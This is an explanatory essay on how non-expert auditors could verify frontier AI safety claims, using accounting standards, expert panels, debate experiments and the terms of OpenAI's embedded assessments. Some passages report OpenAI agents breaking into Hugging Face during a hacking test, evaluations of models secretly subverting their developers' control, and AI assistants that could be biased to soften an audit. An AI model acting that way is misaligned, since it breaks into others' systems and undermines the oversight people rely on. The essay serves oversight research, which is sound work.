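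Anthropic revised both 2026 reports during the review. METR published a review of each version it received, with an appendix describing the differences between versions and METR's methods. It expected the final public text to match the revised version in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised another review if any changes materially affected its opinions. A non-expert auditor should do the same, because a favourable review of one draft is little use if the developer publishes a different one.

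METR worked from documents that Anthropic chose to share. A reviewer working this way can find gaps in an argument, but is much less likely to discover a failed test that nobody mentioned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, writes in its report on third-party assessments that such reviews can expose faulty reasoning, but that documents describe how a developer intended its safeguards to work, and only hands-on testing can show how they perform under attack. A record check would complement this kind of review because it might find a failed test that the documents left out.

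An auditor also can't treat METR's published reviews as the work of its own specialist. Under IESBA's rules, information that an outside organisation publishes for general use does not count as an external expert's work, even if an expert produced it. The auditor didn't set the questions and can't require further work. The reviews are still better evidence than Anthropic's word alone.

### The Hugging Face investigation

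In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI let outside experts investigate how the agents behaved. The investigation shows what skilled reviewers can do when they have far more material than they have time to review.

The team consisted of two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit, according to the magazine Mother Jones. OpenAI at first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

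In its August 2026 report, METR counted about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading all of these over six eight-hour days would each have had to read about eight a minute without a break. The team therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which it acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers."

One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote on social media that the AI agents' analyses often missed key details and were often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He added that the field lacks good ways to understand what many AI agents working together are doing. Mother Jones concludes that the investigation was not exactly a complete study. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticisms of the AI agents come from the investigators themselves.

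OpenAI provided the investigation's AI processing, worth about $400,000, for free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press summary on the website of the California state senator who wrote SB 813. The model that did the analysis came from the same family as the models that took part in the attack.

By the accountants' criteria, the team's main problem was capability rather than competence. It had too little time to read the evidence and depended on OpenAI, the company under investigation, for computing. That dependence also matters for objectivity, because a reviewer who can't afford to work without a company's help is in a weak position if the company sets conditions. OpenAI's free credits aren't proof that the team softened its findings, and the researchers' frankness about their methods suggests that they didn't. Using a related model is a separate worry, because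 AI models often make the same mistakes.

When a specialist's report contains disclaimers or limitations like these that affect how a financial auditor can use it, AS 1210 usually calls for additional procedures. For the Hugging Face material, an auditor could have asked human experts to read a random sample of the messages and compare them with the AI agents' summaries. This would have given readers an error rate instead of a general warning.

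### Transluce and OpenAI's other assessors

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced with four outside assessors in November 2026. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring and whether models behave as their developers intend, which is called alignment. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find and fix unwanted behaviour.

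The fourth assessor, Transluce, has the task closest to reviewing the virus test. It will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which the company runs after a model's main training, and look for gaps and possible improvements. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a methodology review. Such a review can reveal that a test is so easy that it gives no warning, or that a hacking exercise measures puzzle-solving instead of the ability to carry out real attacks. It can't catch mistakes that appear only when someone runs the test.

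OpenAI has said reports will follow. When Transluce's report appears, a non-expert auditor could look for a list of the gaps Transluce found and check whether OpenAI fixed each one. The auditor should also note which material Transluce could see, since Mother Jones reports that OpenAI must approve its access in advance.

Goodfire's role is different because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Goodfire is helping OpenAI improve its models, so it resembles a company's specialist more than an auditor's. If an auditor later hired Goodfire to judge whether OpenAI's training methods worked, Goodfire would be reviewing work it had contributed to.

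None of the four assignments, as ITPro describes them, covers biology, so a developer could have all four assessors in its offices and still have no outsider able to mark the nine doubtful answers in the virus test.

### Subcontractors, consortia and standing panels

The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can rigorously assess frontier models, and that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a subject such as biosecurity. Its members have an interest in keeping assessments flexible, but METR's appearance in so many of these examples supports the claim of scarcity.

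Suppose twelve developers each release two models a year, and each model needs two specialists to review it in each of the four areas that Amodei listed. That makes 192 assignments a year, or nearly ten for each specialist in a pool of 20.

Developers also compete with auditors for these specialists. They often hire outside subject experts to design tests, a practice the Forum calls supplementation. This can improve the tests, but a biosecurity expert who helped write a test is harder for an auditor to use as its reviewer.

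Brundage and colleagues suggested that auditing bodies could fill gaps in their knowledge by subcontracting or forming a consortium. A public or professional body could also keep a standing panel of experts it has already vetted.

| | Supply | Independence | Coverage of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcontracting | Can draw on working scientists who have never tested AI | The auditor chooses the specialist, but the developer usually pays the auditor | Flexible, if the auditor recognises what knowledge is missing |
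| Consortium | Relies on a small number of existing organisations | One member's ties to the developer can affect the whole group | Broad from the start, but fixed by who joins |
| Standing panel | Shares scarce experts among many audits | Neither the developer nor the auditor decides who is on the list | Limited to the fields on the list |

Subcontracting suits the virus test best if the only question is whether nine answers are correct, because many virologists could mark them without knowing anything about AI. But an accounting firm may not realise it also needs someone to examine how the model's answers were elicited. The Illinois rule on auditors' competence seems to allow subcontracting.

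A consortium that includes an AI evaluator would be more likely to notice the missing search tool. But its members would have to agree on who is responsible for the final opinion. If the accountant signs for the records, the evaluator for the elicitation and the virologist for the marks, nobody may have considered whether 62 is good evidence that the model is safe. ISA 620 avoids this gap in financial audits by making the auditor responsible for the whole opinion.

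Standing panels reduce the problem of choosing experts, because a body with its own expertise does the vetting. The panel could also record over time how well its members judge answers of known quality. But if the same few people review every developer, their shared mistakes will affect every audit, and they may grow too close to the companies they see each year. Panels can also be slow. The one Judge Pointer appointed for the breast implant cases took about two years.

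For the virus test, the auditor could combine two of these arrangements by choosing virologists at random from a standing panel and hiring them as subcontractors. The developer could object to someone with a conflict of interest but could not propose a replacement. The auditor would also need a specialist in AI testing, and would probably have far fewer of them to choose from.

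## Hearing opposing experts and using AI assistance

People can often recognise a flaw they could not have found themselves. An accountant reviewing the virus test might never think to ask how many attempts the model had at each question. But if a critic says one attempt was too few, because a real user would keep trying, the accountant can follow the argument, put it to the developer's expert and notice if the expert avoids it. The Florida judges who overlooked a missing control group had read about the study with nobody to point out the problem.

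Hearing opposing experts works only if the critic knows the field, sees the records and has a reason to look for faults, and the developer's expert replies. Goldman warned that a well-coached speaker can fake skill at answering objections. Scientists and courts have designed procedures that make such faking harder.

### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution to settle the scientific questions behind public controversies. Governments often had to make decisions about technology before scientists agreed, and members of their advisory committees had often already made up their minds. According to *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010), Kantrowitz wanted to separate scientific questions from moral and political ones, keep the roles of judge and advocate apart, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of distinguished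 judges to the proposal. Journalists named it the "science court".

A White House task force chaired by Kantrowitz published a detailed plan for a science court in 1976. Advocates for each side would put forward statements of fact, and any that the other side did not contest would stand. The judges would rule on the rest or declare that there was no basis for a finding. They would not recommend policy. *Science Court Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 1977) describes the purpose as helping non-scientists make informed decisions.

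Critics objected to nearly every part of the plan. Barry Casper argued that choosing which factual questions to ask is a political judgment. In the virus test, for example, a court that examined only the danger from novices would overlook the danger from trained biologists. Richard Talbott thought that anyone competent to judge a dispute would already have firm views on it. Abraham Sofaer objected that adversarial procedures are designed for fairness and poorly suited to finding the truth. Others feared that the court's rulings would become official doctrine. The Carter administration, which took office in January 1977, had other priorities, and nobody tried the full procedure on a major dispute.

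The sociologist Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, tried a smaller version in a dispute over whether high-voltage power lines in New York State endangered health. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that the opposing scientists had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. He asked the two who feared the lines were harmful to list their factual claims, then sent the list to their opponents, who called the claims vague and untestable. The two revised the list, and their opponents found it much improved.

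In this and other small trials, the two sides disagreed about fewer facts than anyone had expected, and the existing data could not settle the remaining disagreements. Mazur concluded that a science court didn't need judges and that a referee could help the experts write one list of facts they accepted and another of facts they disputed.

Mazur's version suits a non-expert auditor better than Kantrowitz's, because Kantrowitz's judges needed scientific training and a referee mainly has to insist on clear statements. But Mazur had degrees in physics and engineering, so his trials don't show that an accountant would do as well. An auditor does have one advantage over Mazur, because rerunning a test can often supply missing data about an AI model.

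Mazur also noticed that the side winning the policy argument never wanted to take part. A developer whose model has scored below the threshold is on the winning side, so the audit contract or a statute would have to require it to cooperate.

### Concurrent evidence in Australia

Australian courts use a procedure that lawyers call the "hot tub", in which opposing experts give evidence together. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016), the court may order the experts to meet beforehand without the parties' lawyers and write a joint report on where they agree, partly agree and disagree, and why. An expert must not follow an instruction to withhold agreement.

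At the hearing, experts in the same field take the oath and sit together. Each may summarise their opinion, and the judge then takes them through the disputed issues one at a time. They may question each other, the lawyers may cross-examine them, and at the end they can say whether they have changed their minds. The judge must prevent one expert from overwhelming another. Judges nearly always follow a court-appointed expert's advice, but in this format, known as a hot tub, they have at least two opinions to compare.

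Oxera's *Using the ‘hot tub’* describes experts who disagreed only because the parties paying them had given them different assumptions. Nobody had asked whether each would reach the other's conclusion under the other's assumptions, which a non-expert can easily ask. In the virus test, the developer's expert may be assuming that the user asks once, while the critic assumes that the user asks ten times with a search tool. They might agree about what the model would do for each user, and the auditor would then only need to establish which user the safety claim covers.

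The court cautions that hearing experts together may not help a judge in patent cases that depend entirely on a conflict within the experts' field. An auditor could find it just as hard to resolve a dispute between two virologists over whether a protocol would work.

### A procedure for the virus test

An auditor could combine Mazur's lists with the Australian hearing as follows.

1. The auditor chooses a critic with no ties to the developer and pays the critic from a budget fixed in the audit contract, so that the developer can't cut the money when the objections become awkward. The critic sees the same records as the developer's expert.
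2. The developer's expert explains in short, numbered claims why the evaluation design supports the conclusion.
3. The critic objects to particular claims and says how each objection could change the score or the decision.
4. The developer's expert answers every objection in writing. For each dispute that remains, both experts name the evidence that would change their view.
5. The two experts meet without the developer's managers and write a joint list of what they accept and what they dispute.
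6. The auditor questions them together, one dispute at a time, and asks for any affordable test that could settle it.
7. The auditor records which disputes remain and whether any of them could move the score across the threshold.

The fourth step gives a non-expert something to check. If an expert said in advance that a certain result would change her mind, and that result occurs, the auditor can see whether she changed it. It is also useful for the auditor to know if an expert can't name any evidence that would change her mind.

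The record for the virus test might look like this.

| Dispute | What would change the developer's expert's view | What would change the critic's view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine failed answers | Two outside virologists pass an answer without seeing its mark | The same two virologists fail it | The virologists pass six and disagree about three |
| One attempt per question | The score rises by at least five points with ten attempts | The score hardly changes | The developer declines to rerun the test, so the dispute remains |
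| Whether the questions measure the danger | Novices do much better at harmless laboratory work with the model's help | A large trial finds no benefit | Nobody can finish a trial before the release, so the dispute remains |

The six passes raise the score from 62 to 68. If two of the three disputed answers also deserve a pass, the score reaches the threshold of 70. The auditor still can't tell whether they do, but now knows that the decision may depend on those three answers and that the developer refused an inexpensive test.

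### Debate experiments with hidden texts

AI researchers have tested whether hearing two sides helps people who know less than the experts. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate the answers to hard reading-comprehension questions. The debaters had the passage, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. For comparison, other judges heard from one expert, who argued for the correct answer half the time, in an arrangement called consultancy. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

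The causes of the errors also differed. In the debates, 46% of errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater might avoid. In the consultancies, 52% came from the expert obscuring the relevant evidence, and a more skilled expert might be better at hiding it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters and again hid the passage from the judges. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. In consultancy, judges agreed with a stronger AI consultant more often and were less accurate as a result, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025).

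*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) used weak AI models as judges on a much wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

This difference matters for audits. A judge who hasn't read a story can still see that a line is decisive when a debater quotes it. But if a virologist quotes the sentence in which the model recommends a growth medium, an accountant still won't know whether cells would grow in it.

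Some disputes about an evaluation do resemble the hidden-text experiments. If the critic says the software cut off long answers, the auditor can check the log. Debate should help a non-expert most when the critic can point to something in the records that anyone can understand.

### Results since 2025

Later experiments have used people who lack knowledge of a subject or hold mistaken beliefs about it. Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Participants were more accurate after an AI debate than after hearing one AI consultant. The accuracy of people with mainstream views fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their initial belief.

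The experiment closest to an auditor's situation is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its 507 participants had no expertise in the topics, which were ten little-known scientific and technological developments. No text was hidden from them. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for three turns of about 100 words.

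| Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both debate gains were statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that the individual debate group had only about 92 people, too few to rule out that they were still guessing afterwards. The researchers had also arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic, so the starting figure was low and left plenty of room for improvement.

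Confidence helped predict accuracy. In a larger pooled sample, judgments with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments reached that level. Group discussion after a debate did not improve judgments, but combining separate votes worked well. An audit team could therefore have its members write down their verdicts and confidence before discussing them.

The 2023 and 2024 experiments used different questions, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Still, the newer results suggest that hearing both sides helps much less when the judge lacks knowledge of the subject than when the judge only lacks access to a text. A non-expert who has heard both sides of a virology dispute is somewhat more likely to be right, but not by enough to justify overruling a specialist.

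Letting an AI judge decide is no safer. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments with four oversight games in which debate outperformed the alternatives, but every method became less effective as the supervised system grew stronger.

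Another experiment offers some support for Mazur's approach. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. This method beat debate by an average of 6.3% with the weakest judge, but did slightly worse than debate with stronger judges. The experiment used only AI judges and one pair of advisers, so it is weak evidence that a joint list would help an accountant more than a debate would.

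### Persuasion and very long arguments

The more persuasive expert may win even with the weaker case, and the developer can probably afford to hire that expert. AI makes this more worrying. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, in text conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In another study, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

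The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from producing more information. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

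An auditor can use the same remedy by limiting the length of each turn and the number of claims in it, and by requiring every claim to cite a record or a test. Both experts should also have the same AI help. Otherwise the developer's expert might write replies with a powerful unreleased model while the critic works alone.

These results come from ordinary people who discussed politics with one persuader at a time and had no duty to check anything. An auditor who hears a capable critic reply to each claim may be harder to mislead. The auditor also doesn't have to pick a winner under the procedure for the virus test. A persuasive expert can still talk the auditor out of recording a dispute, so the critic should have the right to keep any unresolved objection on the list.

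A long argument can be unsound even when every step looks fine. If the developer's expert defends the score with an argument of 40 steps, each with a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, assuming that errors in the steps are independent. The critic may be sure that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say where the mistake is. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Theorists have proposed forms of debate that would limit the problem, but it is simpler for an auditor who can't follow an argument to ask for a shorter one or a direct test, since the developer has the burden of supporting its score. For example, instead of arguing that one attempt is enough, the developer could run the test with ten attempts.

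A critic may also miss a flaw, especially in a small field where both experts learned the same methods. The auditor could test the critic by asking another specialist to plant a flaw in a copy of the evaluation design and seeing whether the critic finds it.

### AI assistants from the company under audit

An auditor could use an AI model to search thousands of transcripts, explain virology or suggest objections to the evaluation design. But asking one assistant whether the evaluation is sound amounts to a consultancy, which did not help the non-experts in the study by Carro and colleagues. The advisers in that study argued for the false statement in half of the sessions. A good assistant would be wrong less often, but the auditor still couldn't tell which answers were wrong. It is safer to ask for the strongest case on each side and then check the records each case cites.

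The assistant may also come from the company under audit, as it did when outside investigators used OpenAI's models to study the Hugging Face attack. A company that supplies the assistant controls its training and may add instructions that the auditor can't see. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers of persuasive AI could favour one side in a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A developer could similarly bias an audit by making its assistant less likely to criticise the company's tests. If the assistant runs on the company's computers, the company might also be able to read the auditor's questions and learn which weaknesses the auditor has noticed.

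The assistant could mislead the auditor even if nobody intends it to. If it comes from the same model family as the AI grader, it may share the grader's mistakes. An assistant with safeguards against biological misuse might also refuse to discuss the most dangerous answers, which are the ones the auditor most needs to understand.

If the auditor uses a competitor's assistant, the developer doesn't control it, but the competitor may benefit from a harsh audit, and models from different companies still share many errors. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, can run on the auditor's own computers, so the questions stay private. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, and it will still have whatever biases its maker gave it.

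An auditor can test AI assistants for bias before relying on them. A specialist would plant similar flaws in several evaluation reports, and the auditor would give each assistant the same reports, once with the developer's name on them and once with a competitor's. If the developer's assistant finds fewer flaws when the developer's name is on the reports, the auditor should use a different assistant. An assistant that passes could still behave differently in the real audit, so someone should also read a random sample of the transcripts it described as harmless.

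## What the auditor can state in the report

Other people will act on the auditor's conclusion, but they can't tell from a sentence like "the company complied" how much work lies behind it. Accountants therefore use standard wording, most of which comes from two IAASB standards. ISAE 3000 covers assurance on matters other than past financial statements. ISRS 4400 covers agreed-upon procedures, in which an accountant carries out a fixed list of checks and reports the findings.

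### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

Reasonable assurance is the higher of the two levels in ISAE 3000. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the developer complied, in all material respects, with its framework." A matter is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions.

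For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong and words the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer did not comply." The value of this conclusion depends on how well the auditor looked for problems. An accountant who read all hundred answers in the virus test without understanding any of them could truthfully report that nothing had come to their attention. To guard against this, ISAE 3000 requires the person in charge to know the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion. The report must also summarise the work done.

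Both levels of assurance need suitable criteria, which are standards for measurement that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The developer's written scoring rule can be the criterion for checking whether the developer calculated the score of 62 correctly. There are no agreed criteria for whether a frontier model is safe, so an auditor would struggle to give either level of assurance on that question, however good the evidence.

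In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the accountant reports findings but gives no opinion. Under ISRS 4400, the findings must be facts that others can verify, so two accountants who follow the same procedure should get equivalent results. This suits a record check well. However, the client, not the accountant, is responsible for whether the procedures suit their purpose. A developer could leave out the comparison between the inventory of runs and the computing logs, and a reader would notice only if they knew it should be there.

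### Qualified conclusions and disclaimers

An auditor modifies a conclusion after finding something materially wrong or failing to get enough evidence. Accountants call the second case a scope limitation. The wording of the conclusion depends on how widespread the problem is.

| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found something wrong | Qualified conclusion: "except for..." | Adverse conclusion |
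| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified conclusion: "except for the possible effects of..." | Disclaimer: no conclusion |

If the developer of the virus test had lost one day's access logs, the auditor could qualify the conclusion about the number of runs. If the developer refused to show any logs, the auditor would have to disclaim a conclusion on that point. A disclaimer doesn't mean it did anything wrong.

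ISAE 3000 also forbids an accountant to accept work as an assurance engagement if the client's restrictions would make a disclaimer likely, unless the law requires it. The accountant may not switch from reasonable to limited assurance just because the evidence for reasonable assurance is unavailable. Without this second rule, an auditor who had failed to establish something could still publish a mild, reassuring statement about it.

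### Three conclusions for the virus test

Suppose the auditor has done only the record checks. The conclusion would take the form of agreed-upon procedures:

> We compared the developer's list of test runs with its computing and access logs and found one complete run. We recalculated the score from the graders' marks and obtained 62. The threshold of 70 was in the developer's policy before the run. We did not assess whether the marks were correct or whether the test measures the danger, and we give no opinion on the model's safety.

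A reader may infer that the developer added up the marks correctly and that the logs show no sign of an unreported run, but cannot infer whether a virologist would agree with the marks.

Next, suppose the auditor has a virologist prepare 40 sound answers and 40 unsound ones, and plants them among the real ones:

> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the graders departed from the written grading procedure. They failed all 40 of the planted unsound answers, but they also failed 4 of the 40 planted sound ones. That is an error rate of 10% on sound answers (95% interval: 3% to 24%). The interval includes rates of about 11.4% or more, at which the model's true score would be 70 or higher. We therefore reach no conclusion on whether the model is below the threshold.

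This conclusion combines limited assurance about the procedure with a disclaimer about the score. If the graders wrongly failed 10% of sound answers and passed no unsound ones, 62 passes would imply about 69 sound answers. The reader may infer that the developer's margin is too small given this error rate.

For the last version, two virologists with no ties to the developer re-mark all hundred answers:

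> In our opinion, the score under the developer's rubric is between 69 and 71. The virologists passed every answer that the developer's graders had passed, plus seven that the graders had failed. The virologists disagreed among themselves about two more. The evidence does not support the developer's statement that the model scored below 70. No specialist in AI testing took part, so we reach no conclusion on whether one attempt without a search tool shows the model's full ability.

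Here the auditor gives a positive opinion on a narrow question. The reader may infer that the developer can't rely on this score to avoid the safeguards, but not that the model is dangerous. The reader also can't assume that 71 is the worst case, because nobody on the team assessed the elicitation.

All three are compatible with a favourable audit in Illinois. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor there reports on compliance and internal controls and must also recommend improvements. Suppose the auditor found that the developer had substantially complied. If the framework promised only to compare the graders' score with the threshold, the developer did that, and a reader of the finding would not learn about the seven answers. The finding would cover other matters that the virus-test conclusions omit, such as whether a senior employee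 could delay a release. But "substantially complied" could describe a developer that published a summary a day late or one whose second grader never did the marking, so the report should list every departure.

Readers also need to know who did the work and under what conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on 28 earlier works about AI evaluation to propose a checklist covering six topics: the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access and resources, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. OpenAI has also written that the most useful evaluation reports specify which claim the test set-up was designed to examine. An auditor without technical expertise can provide nearly all of this information.

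### The terms of OpenAI's embedded assessments

The conditions of access can matter as much as the auditor's skill. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The agreements OpenAI announced in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower than that promise.

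Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team will examine subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, lists four claims for Apollo to assess:

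- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Organising the work around claims fits the accountants' approach. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the agreement, draws on auditing in other high-stakes industries and proposes that evaluators verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and publish the results.

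Apollo will see relevant code and data, training records that include the model's available reasoning, and intermediate versions of models, which it can query. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or a security risk, or if it is valuable intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

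OpenAI selects the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, NPR reports, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the findings, but an employee with an unfavourable fact to report may expect the company to hear about it. An attestation is also still the company's own statement, and ISAE 3000 treats a client's written statements as necessary evidence that is never sufficient alone.

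OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can state how each redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can also disclose when OpenAI has declined an attestation and explain the consequences. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights.

The four restrictions affect a report in different ways, and an auditor with Apollo's rights could explain each in a sentence.

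| Restriction | What it reduces | What the auditor could write |
|---|---|---|
| Scoped access | The evidence the auditor can gather | "We examined one training run and reach no conclusion about others." |
| Approved staff contacts | The chance of hearing about a problem that nobody recorded | "The developer approved everyone we interviewed and refused two people we proposed." |
| Company attestation | The evidence the auditor can publish | "The developer declined to attest to a statement that bears on this conclusion." |
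| Redaction | The evidence readers can check | "Readers cannot verify this finding, because the developer removed the supporting data." |

Illinois law gives readers less help with redactions. According to DLA Piper, the developer makes the redactions, and the published report must describe their character and justification. It is more useful to know that the main conclusion depended on a missing page than to know that the page contained trade secrets. State officials also receive the redacted version, and the law gives them no explicit right to the original.

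### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' case

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can use a process to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, described the access as deep and aimed at the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

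Anthropic shares OpenAI's concern about secrets. It has also promised METR's staff "employee-like access" but excludes categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models) because of the risk of leaks, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

Critics think OpenAI's restrictions go much further than confidentiality requires. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each. It also cites a footnote in which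 OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but says the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

Apollo Research accepted terms that fall short of its standard. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for the same access an employee has, because testing only the finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development.

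The disagreement became public in early December 2026. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen said evaluators had access to transcripts, monitors, staff and OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns from rewards. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't yet tell exactly what the limit on access is.

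Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That may be too sweeping, because the four claims need different evidence. Records of one reinforcement learning run could support a conclusion about the incentives in that run, but showing that no model had attempted subversion during internal use would require records of that use. If the access stays as Meinke describes it, Apollo could honestly report a narrow conclusion on training and a disclaimer on internal use.

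An accountant who expected to disclaim an opinion on everything would have to decline the work. Apollo is not bound by that rule, and it has a reason to continue because it can publish the limits of its review, and a detailed account of what OpenAI would not show it is useful to regulators. The value of that account depends on people reading it, and not just the announcement that six outside experts spent four months inside the company.

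### The false-assurance objection

Many people will see only that an outsider audited the model and conclude that it is safe. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what auditors deliver. In *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993), Brenda Porter surveyed auditors, company officials and members of the public in New Zealand. She attributed 34% of the gap to unreasonable expectations, 50% to duties that the public could reasonably expect but the profession's standards did not require, and 16% to auditors who seemed to fall short of existing standards.

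Her figures are old and concern financial audits, but they suggest that clearer wording can close only part of the gap. A reader who hears that someone audited a biological safety test can reasonably assume that a biologist looked at the answers. When an expectation is that reasonable, it is better to do the extra work than to reword the report. A patient who trusted the CE mark on a PIP implant could also reasonably assume that somebody had compared the gel purchases with the number of implants.

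In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl worries more about auditors' incentives than about readers' misunderstandings. He is replying to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations. Under Fathom's proposal, the government would set safety outcomes and license private verifiers to check for them. Developers who volunteer for checks would gain partial protection from liability, and a verifier that fails to secure the outcomes could lose its licence. Freedman argues that this would "insulate the facts" from political choices about coercion. Supporters also expect verifiers to compete by finding better ways to measure safety.

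Scholl responds with the example of credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an agency thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government certification, as Fathom's verifiers would. But the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost business at once. Scholl expects AI verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price. Customers may not object, because much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other people.

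The comparison with credit ratings fits some audits better than others. A AAA rating gave investors a single grade they could use without reading further. A report on agreed-upon procedures gives no grade, so a developer has less to gain from shopping for a lenient auditor. But that incentive returns if the law gives developers a benefit for passing an audit. California's SB 813 reduces the incentive by making the audit relevant in court but not conclusive.

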